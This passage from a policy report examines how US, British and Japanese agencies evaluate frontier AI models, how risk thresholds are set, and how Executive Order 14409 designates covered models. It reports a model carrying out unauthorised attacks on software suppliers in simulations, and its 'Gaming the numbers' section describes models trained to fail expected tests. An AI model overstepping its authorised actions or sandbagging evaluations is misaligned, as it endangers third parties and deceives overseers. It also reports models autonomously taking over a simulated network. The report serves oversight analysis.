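Finally, the evaluator reports its findings, often to several audiences. The developer can use them to improve the product, and agency experts discuss them through TRAINS. Before June 2026, CAISI also published some reports. In one, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading US models. These reports let a state government or a hospital's security team learn things they could not have tested themselves.

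Speed matters at this last step too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, after which nobody could recall it. The joint report came out on 23 July but was only preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting setup limited the evaluators to a selection of their cyber tests, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

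### The British and Japanese evaluators

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and announced closer work with the Home Office on crime and with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute's closest security partner appears to be the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice for businesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* mentions that the institute has also worked with the Government Cyber Coordination Centre on using models to find weaknesses in the government's own systems.

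Britain has kept its evaluator, AISI, in a civilian ministry while giving it security partners, and the institute still publishes a great deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, is meant for the public as well as officials. The institute's other work ranges from biological models to persuasion and fraud. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now has about eight times CAISI's budget.

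The UK and US AI Safety Institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Working together gives each institute a second opinion. But UK AISI has no statute of its own, and a minister could probably make it publish less.

Japan gives the ministries a more formal role. It set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. A liaison council includes the Cabinet Office, the national security secretariat, the police, and the ministries for defence, foreign affairs, communications, education and the economy, among others. It is separate from the AI Strategic Headquarters, where ministers sit. The council gives even a ministry with no technical staff a regular place to request work. TRAINS does this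 less well because it is a group of technical experts on national security. The institute's best-known early products were guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming for companies, which nearly every ministry can support. A council this broad might find it harder to agree on publishing an alarming result about one company's model.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

UK AISI's cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrate what a shared evaluator can offer other agencies. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit one weakness to reach hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real attacker has to combine many such skills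 in sequence across several machines.

The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack begins after the intruder has gained a foothold and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Some older models had fewer attempts at that limit, or a lower limit.

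In the April results, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, and it completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish "Cooling Tower", a second range that involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

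Anthropic then gave the institute a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the new version took over "The Last Ones" twice as often as the earlier one and solved "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved "The Last Ones" three times.

| Model | Results published | Full takeovers of "The Last Ones" in ten attempts |
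|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |

With only ten attempts per checkpoint, these counts alone would not prove that the newer checkpoint was better. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. The newer checkpoint's success on the second range makes the improvement much more believable.

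The two checkpoints also confused people outside government. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that some early comparisons found Mythos Preview hardly better than GPT-5.5 because they used the first checkpoint, while Anthropic gave selected organisations the stronger one. An official who receives a result under a model's public name should ask which version the evaluator tested.

A ministry learns from the range results that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network without human help once someone has let it in. A health department whose hospitals run old software has good reason to worry about that. Even a 30 per cent success rate is serious, because an attacker who makes three independent attempts has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

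A security service that guards hardened networks learns much less from the same result. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers deliberately left a path through it. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert someone and spoil the next one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need active defenders, though such tests are considerably more complex and expensive. UK AISI has said it is building ranges with active defenders.

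Officials also cannot learn from the range how many people would misuse a model, or how well the developer's safeguards would stop them. An economics ministry needs estimates of both to compare the damage with the value of an early release.

The result also goes out of date quickly. In February UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even at the February pace, the best model could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a six-month-old result would indicate. The institute cautions that its suite has few of the longest tasks and that the trend is not a forecast. Still, by July four publicly released models had taken over "The Last Ones", one of them in seven of ten attempts.

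### CAISI's year of trouble

While UK AISI was publishing these results, CAISI was losing its leaders and its public role. Accounts differ on why Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's post so quickly in April. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had chosen another candidate, the scientist Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the paperwork. But MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials connected his removal with the administration's dispute with the company. On that account, the White House chose CAISI's director, rather than the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

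White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the administration finished Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In June, after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

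The dispute was about who should control evaluation. Cairncross and Bessent wanted to give security concerns more weight, and some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the testing. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A national-security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

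OpenAI backed CAISI and asked for it to have more money and duties. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason as well as a public one, since analysts thought developers might fear delays if security officials judged their models. Sacks objected to overzealous testing, whoever ran it. Senator Ted Budd defended CAISI's research in a June letter copied to the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the White House and the National Security Agency. Budd (2026) argued that more of this research would make the American industry more competitive.

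Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting director, and that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The department had not named one by November.

Publication did not stop completely, since the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared three days after the news of Fall's resignation. But that report concerned a Chinese model, and its main finding, that Kimi K3 trailed the best US models, was welcome in Washington. In August, members of Congress asked why CAISI had stopped publishing.

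The White House then became more involved in the center's daily work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running CAISI before the June halt, and security officials did not simply seize control of it.

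Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The article put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, which would make UK AISI's about $80 million. With so little money, CAISI has to rely on other agencies for experts and on developers for access, and is in a weak position to resist either.

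### Secrecy, closeness and trust

There are serious reasons to give security officials more control. The best tests of weapons knowledge use secret information, and a detailed account of which flaws a model can exploit would help attackers. Developers may also share an unreleased model more readily if they know its weaknesses won't be publicized right away. A small unit inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, as the national-security memorandum showed. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

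Keeping CAISI inside the Commerce Department would not make it neutral either, because an economics ministry has its own reasons to be lenient with exporters.

Critics told the Associated Press they fear the same softness from the White House, where officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No altered finding has come to light, so their worry is about what the arrangement permits. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain such decisions in public. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for nonpartisan technical experts.

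The British record suggests that the June halt was broader than secrecy required. UK AISI published how many steps Mythos Preview had completed and what the range lacked, without revealing a method of attack. It also disclosed its own incident. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to work with it. This is the experience of one country with a larger budget and a less divided government, but it is direct evidence that an evaluator can work with intelligence agencies and publish useful results.

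Publishing test results also helps other agencies. Staff at an agency outside TRAINS can read a public report without a security clearance or an invitation, and can challenge a colleague who cites the result selectively. Without public reports, the officials who control the results can decide which agencies may use them in an argument. On 28 September, for example, UK AISI published a finding about GPT-6 Astra, an American model, on a British government website where US regulators could read it. UK AISI found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

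Closeness to the White House is easier to defend if the lines of authority are clear. A president's staff can reasonably ask for results quickly and decide what to do about them. They have much less justification for influencing which tests are run or how a finding is worded, and an informal reporting line makes that influence hard to detect. If a finding changed, neither Congress nor the other agencies would know whether to question Raman, Lutnick or the White House.

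## Turning test results into a risk threshold

UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Even if that finding is accurate and fairly worded, a minister cannot use it alone to decide whether to delay the model, restrict who may use it or leave it alone. Someone first has to estimate how much the ability changes the chance of real harm and how bad that harm would be, and then decide how much risk the country will accept.

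No single agency can do all of this. An evaluator can measure the ability, and a security service may know something about the criminals who would use it, but neither has the authority to decide how many deaths or how much damage is tolerable. Governments can skip the harder steps by basing a rule on something easier to measure. The main types of threshold differ in how many of those steps they skip.

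### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave the first systematic account of how compute, capability and risk thresholds fit together. It assigns each type a different role instead of treating them as substitutes.

Compute thresholds let officials pick out the models that deserve attention before those models exist, because a developer can forecast a model's training computation before training starts. Koessler and colleagues reject using these thresholds to decide whether a model may be released, because computation is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for harm. They approve of the EU's 10^25 FLOP rule and of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had a reporting threshold of 10^26, because both mainly used computation to decide which developers had to do more testing and provide more information.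 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The proxy has grown weaker since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the computation used in pre-training, the first and most general round of a model's training, as an example of a measure that can mislead regulators. Much progress now comes from later rounds of training and from letting a model work longer on each answer, and this measure counts neither. A model trained on specialised data could also be dangerous in one field while doing badly on general tests.

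Koessler and colleagues make capability thresholds the main trigger for extra safeguards because evaluators can test whether a model has reached them. In 2024, however, developers seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict if attackers are few or defences are good. It may also make thresholds inconsistent, so that a company could accept far more expected deaths from a cyber ability than from a biological one without noticing.

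A risk threshold avoids that inconsistency because officials can state it in the same units, such as expected deaths per year, for every kind of harm. They also set it before they see the estimate for a particular model, so it is harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. The risk is hard to estimate, though, because there have been few AI incidents to learn from and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on attackers and society's weak points. If they work separately, each has to guess at the information the other has.

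| Threshold | Best use | Main strength | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Choosing which models to examine | Developers can forecast it before training | Two steps removed from harm |
| Capability | Triggering safeguards | Evaluators can test for it | Leaves out attackers and defences |
| Risk | Helping to set capability thresholds | States directly what officials care about | Estimates are still unreliable |

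As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company state a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, the risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. For instance, crossing it might oblige a developer to notify the regulator or run deeper tests.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that in practice the field still mostly expresses acceptable risk through capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless gave the company only 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because OpenAI does not explicitly connect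 this definition to its capability thresholds. An outsider therefore cannot tell what probability of thousands of deaths the company would accept.

Some newer research tries to supply the missing probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked factors in which the probability of each factor depends on the ones leading to it. For a cyberattack, the factors might include the model's skill, the strength of its safeguards and the number of capable attackers. When a new test result arrives, analysts can change one factor and recalculate the rest. This would suit a joint evaluation because one agency could challenge another's figure for attackers without rejecting the whole estimate, although the method would not make poorly known figures more certain.

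### How older regulators chose their numbers

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have used numerical limits for decades. They can set these limits by looking at the risks people already accept in daily life, copying another industry's limits, or weighing costs against benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, most appear to have copied another industry's limits.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, divides risks into three regions. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases, and a risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable. People tolerate a risk in the middle region for its benefits, as long as those responsible keep it "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with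 major chemical hazards, traces the scheme to a 1992 document about nuclear power stations.

The upper boundary for an individual's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Public concern often matters more than these figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for commercial adventure activities, even though few people had died in such activities.

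HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this general limit on a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements were made, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

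In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals that compare a plant's risk with risks people already face. One goal is that a normally operating plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer. Cancer kills roughly two Americans in every thousand each year, so the goal allows about two extra deaths per million people a year, close to HSE's lower boundary. The NRC uses its goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements, which is the indirect use that Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

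In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this limit to accident statistics, which suggested that faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. The aim was to get below one. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each failure is a hundredth of the target rate.

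This number is less rigid than it sounds. It comes from a 1988 circular by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not from the regulation itself. The regulation, FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the circular, is voluntary guidance, and manufacturers may show compliance in other ways. The FAA also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability analysis because too many events can lead to an evacuation. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

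That exemption is probably a better model for AI than the one-in-a-billion limit. Aviation's limit rests on a long record of flights and accidents, and there is no such record for AI-assisted biological attacks. HSE likewise often lacked the data to estimate a worker's probability of cancer or asthma from exposure to a workplace chemical, so regulators limited the exposure itself, which inspectors could measure. A capability threshold similarly uses what a model can do, which evaluators can test, in place of a probability of harm that they lack the data to estimate.

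Copying a number from another field also involves a choice of values, because a ministry could defend almost any threshold by choosing which precedent to follow. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

### From tolerated deaths to a capability threshold

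Officials derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. They describe how a model could lead to harm, then look for the capability level at which the estimated harm would exceed the risk threshold. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose a government will tolerate at most 10 added deaths a year from one kind of biological attack. Its security service estimates that people make 50 attempts a year, and its health department estimates that a successful attack would kill 1,000. The added deaths equal the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the deaths per success. The largest permitted increase in the chance of success is therefore 10 ÷ (50 × 1,000) = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points.

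| Tolerated deaths a year | Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Largest permitted increase in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.02 percentage points |
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.002 percentage points |
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.002 percentage points |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 2 percentage points |
| 10 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.0002 percentage points |

In the last two rows, the attempts and the deaths per success are each wrong by a factor of ten, first in one direction and then in the other, so the permitted increase differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two rows. Errors of that size are quite possible for a rare kind of attack. Better testing of the model would not reduce them, though better intelligence about attackers might.

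The example also shows that an average can make a limit sound stricter than it is. Here, ten deaths a year means one additional successful attack per century, with 1,000 deaths. HSE's limit for an accident with 50 or more deaths is one in 5,000 years. If the government applied that frequency to the 50 attempts, the permitted increase would fall to 0.0004 percentage points. HSE designed its criterion for single industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other risks, so the stricter figure may not be right for AI. Still, a government that is especially averse to large disasters should set a threshold that reflects this. The Dutch nuclear regulator does so by requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely.

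No test can directly measure a change of 0.02 percentage points in the success of real attacks, so officials have to translate it into something tests can measure. One method that Koessler and colleagues mention splits a biological attack into five stages: having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, formulating it and releasing it. Suppose an attacker who has completed one stage has a 25 per cent chance of completing the next, and the same chance of completing the first. The whole attack would then succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Within the 0.02-point allowance, a model could raise the success rate from 25 to about 30 per cent at one stage alone, or to about 26 per cent at all five.

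A trial would need about 1,250 people working with the model and as many without it to tell 30 per cent from 25 per cent by the usual statistical standards. A smaller trial that found no significant difference would not show that the model was below the limit. The evaluator would then need an earlier warning sign, such as expert-level answers to written questions about that stage, and the government would have to accept some false alarms.

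The formula also leaves out the possibility that a model may encourage people to try. With a success rate of about one in 1,000, ten more attempts a year would add about ten expected deaths, which would use up the whole allowance even if the model had made nobody more skilful.

### Why ministries disagree on the same evidence

Two ministries can accept the same estimate of risk and still want opposite decisions, as another invented example shows. Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to a serious attack, L the loss from that attack, and C the cost of holding the model back. If holding the model back would prevent the attack, doing so is worthwhile when p × L exceeds C, so a ministry that follows this rule holds the model back once p exceeds C ÷ L. The figures below are in billions of pounds.

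| Ministry | C | L | Acts at | Expected loss if p = 2% | Preferred decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 40 | 5% | 0.8 | Release |
| Security | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% | 2 | Hold |

Both ministries have read the evidence correctly. The economics ministry sees an expected loss of 0.8 against a cost of 2, and the security ministry sees an expected loss of 2 against a cost of 0.5. They will disagree at any probability between 0.5 and 5 per cent. If an evaluator worked for another month and narrowed its estimate from "between 1 and 4 per cent" to "close to 2 per cent", they would still disagree. More testing is worth the delay only if it could plausibly move the estimate outside the range of 0.5 to 5 per cent.

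It helps to find out which number the ministries disagree about. A dispute about p is about facts, even when the facts are hard to get. The evaluator knows most about the model's ability, the security service about the attackers, and the developer about its safeguards. A technical panel can examine their evidence and publish a range. Ministers should not bargain over p, because settling on 2 per cent when the estimates are 1 and 3 would reflect a compromise more than the evidence.

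Disputes about C and L mix facts with values. Economists can estimate what a month's delay would cost in lost sales, and engineers can estimate how many hospitals run vulnerable software. But no expert can settle how much money a country should give up to prevent one death, or whether losses abroad count as much as losses at home. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make these choices, because the harm falls on people outside the company. Similar reasoning applies within a government, where an evaluator has no more right than a developer to decide what risk the public should tolerate, and a security service has little more. The decision belongs to ministers who answer to a parliament, or to the parliament itself. Canvey Island is a reasonable precedent, since specialists estimated the danger and ministers judged whether it was tolerable.

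Some of the gap may exist only because the ministries have different mandates. Suppose the economics ministry counted lost sales and damage to companies, while the security ministry counted delays to its own work and damage to government networks. Their figures would not overlap, so the government should add the two values of C and the two values of L, giving 2.5 and 140. It would then act at about 1.8 per cent and hold the model. But if both ministries had tried to count the same things and one had been more thorough on each figure, the government should use the larger values, 2 and 100. It would then act at 2 per cent, and the calculation would favour neither decision. A vote between the ministries would not show whether they had counted the same things, but officials might be able to find out in an afternoon by comparing both sets of accounts.

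The rule also assumes that holding the model prevents the attack completely, but a rival may be about to release something similar. If holding would remove only half the risk, the ministries would act at 10 per cent and 1 per cent. This adjustment is fair for a government to make but dangerous for developers. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

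Ministries can also restrict who gets a model, instead of fully releasing or holding it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing thresholds mostly concern what developers must do as capability rises and rarely deal with who may obtain that capability. Suppose that selling the invented model only to vetted customers would cut p from 2 to 0.1 per cent, and that both ministries put the cost of this restriction at 0.3 billion. The economics ministry's total expected cost would be 0.34 billion, compared with 0.8 billion for a full release, and the security ministry's would be 0.4 billion, compared with 0.5 billion for holding the model, so both would prefer the restricted release to their original choice.

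HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants has a middle tier too. It normally advises against a large development if the individual risk is above 10 in a million a year, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at anything in between. AI could likewise have a lower threshold that triggers a closer examination and an upper one that stops the release.

### Gaming the numbers

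Developers normally want high test scores, but near a risk threshold they have a reason to want low ones. A developer could give the evaluator a weaker version of its model, allow less time or fewer tools, or train the model to fail questions the developer expects. UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt is part of its result because a smaller limit might have produced fewer takeovers. A threshold should therefore specify the model version, the tools and the effort as well as the score.

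Risk estimates are even easier to skew, since they depend more on judgement. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require outside assessors. Separate assessors could each estimate one stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

Agencies face the same temptation once a formula decides the outcome, because a ministry that wants a release can raise its estimate of C and one that wants a delay can raise its estimate of L. The best protection is to agree on both estimates before anyone sees the test result. Keeping the threshold secret, as the United States does for cyber capabilities, makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials applied it fairly.

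Developers can also get round a threshold through their choice of baseline. Many organisations now assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines and also compare their models with their competitors'. If each of ten successive releases added nine expected deaths a year compared with the model before it, every release would pass a limit of ten, but together they would add ninety. A government can prevent this by fixing the baseline at a certain date, or by setting one allowance for all models together.

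The same problem arises when agencies divide up the harms. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a health department, a cybersecurity agency and an energy ministry each set a limit for their own kind of AI harm, each limit may look reasonable even though nobody has decided whether the total risk is acceptable.

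### When thresholds expire

A compute threshold that once covered a few models will cover more as chips get cheaper, and many of those will be ordinary products. Capability thresholds can fail when a test becomes too easy. UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises went from impossible to mostly solved in about a year. Once several models pass nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. Defences also change, so an ability that once justified a delay may do little damage after companies have fixed their software.

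Risk thresholds last longer because they are defined by harm rather than technology, but the capability thresholds derived from them still go out of date. In the biological example, if the number of attempts rose from 50 to 100 a year, the permitted increase would halve, even with the same model and the same government tolerance. Officials therefore need to repeat the calculation whenever an important input changes.

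Some definitions stay current because their thresholds rise as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This works well for choosing which developers to audit but badly as a trigger for safeguards, because a model could drop out of the category after a year and still have the same dangerous abilities.

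Older regulators also revise their criteria, but slowly. The FAA kept its 1988 circular for 36 years. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed new radiation rules, after an executive order criticised the scientific basis of the existing ones. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the draft upheld the scientific model but dropped the duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Public comments close on 31 August, and the final rule is planned for February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). Seven months is quick for nuclear safety, but at the pace that UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would nearly triple in that time.

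A capability threshold for AI should probably carry a review date, perhaps six months after officials adopt it. The agencies also have to agree beforehand what happens if they miss that date. Where the possible harm is irreversible, it seems better to keep the threshold in force, so that agencies that want a change have to propose a new one. If it lapsed instead, an agency that never wanted it could get rid of it by stalling.

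## How the United States designates a covered frontier model

The US government has adopted a capability threshold for cyber skills, but few people outside the government know where it is set. President Trump called for the threshold in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 specifies who builds the tests, who decides which models count as covered frontier models, and what developers may then offer the government.

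### Who builds, who decides and who is left out

The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to jointly produce a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold for designation. They also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers in the same period. The War Department acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Homeland Security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

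| Official or department | Building the tests and the framework | Making the determination |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Builds, for the War Department | Decides |
| CISA director | Builds, for Homeland Security | Consulted |
| Treasury Secretary | Builds | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted |
| President's science assistant | Consulted | Consulted |
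| Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director | Consulted | Not named |
| Other War Department officials | Not named | Consulted "as appropriate" |
| Energy, Health, State and Justice Departments; FTC | Not named, but the builders may bring in other agencies | Not named |

The Treasury therefore helps to write the tests but has no guaranteed say in the determination, although its secretary was the one who worried about what Mythos could do to banks. Commerce has even less influence. The order does not mention CAISI, which can take part only through NIST. The Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, which supply experts to CAISI's TRAINS taskforce, have no named role either.

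The NSA director's duty to consult is near the bottom of Freeman and Rossi's scale of such duties. The director must ask certain officials for their views, but need not publish a reply, explain a disagreement or wait for anyone's consent.

The wording also leaves some doubt about what the director determines. The phrase "such a determination" follows a sentence about where to set the threshold and could refer only to the threshold. Another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies, without naming an official. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets the order as also giving the director the final decision on individual models, as do most other commentators.

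A developer that wants to take part first asks the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

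The 30-day period comes before the release to those partners, though press reports, including the one in Business Standard, often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The difference could add weeks to the wait for public release, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model.

Designation can widen access to a model as well as delay it. Under Section 2, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

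Section 3 ends with a clause that bars using it to authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The clause covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Section 5 also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue based on the order alone.

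### From 90 days to 30

Officials were already working on AI security policy when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but the model sped up the work, which Wiles led. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the National Cyber Director's office discussed early on having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. The office also held two meetings with companies and trade groups.

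Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft of the order would have made review compulsory. Courts would probably have blocked that requirement. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose preclearance without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The limits of presidential power, as well as the industry's lobbying, probably explain why the signed order made review voluntary.

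By May the draft called for a voluntary system, and Trump planned to sign it on the 21st but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which reproduces the draft, relays a Politico report that Sacks took the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend.

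But Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged the President to sign the order and wanted more oversight of dangerous models.

The document changed very little in the twelve days before Trump signed it. The May draft already contained the NSA director's role, the list of officials to consult on the determination and the clause against licensing. The lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences: the review period fell from 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the Commerce Secretary joined the list of people to consult on building the system. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had obtained a delay but lost the larger argument, since Trump signed practically the same document.

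The shorter, thirty-day period should give testers enough time to run existing tests, but probably not enough to build a new one if a model has an unexpected ability.

The Commerce change is harder to judge. The May draft had the builders consult NIST's director and did not mention the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST. The signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary "through" that director. This gives Commerce a voice at cabinet level, but it may also mean that NIST's technical advice has to suit a secretary whose job includes promoting exports.

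### The companion memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the memorandum is meant to speed up the use of AI in national security. Agencies must work with developers to give national security staff wide access to the most capable models. They must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

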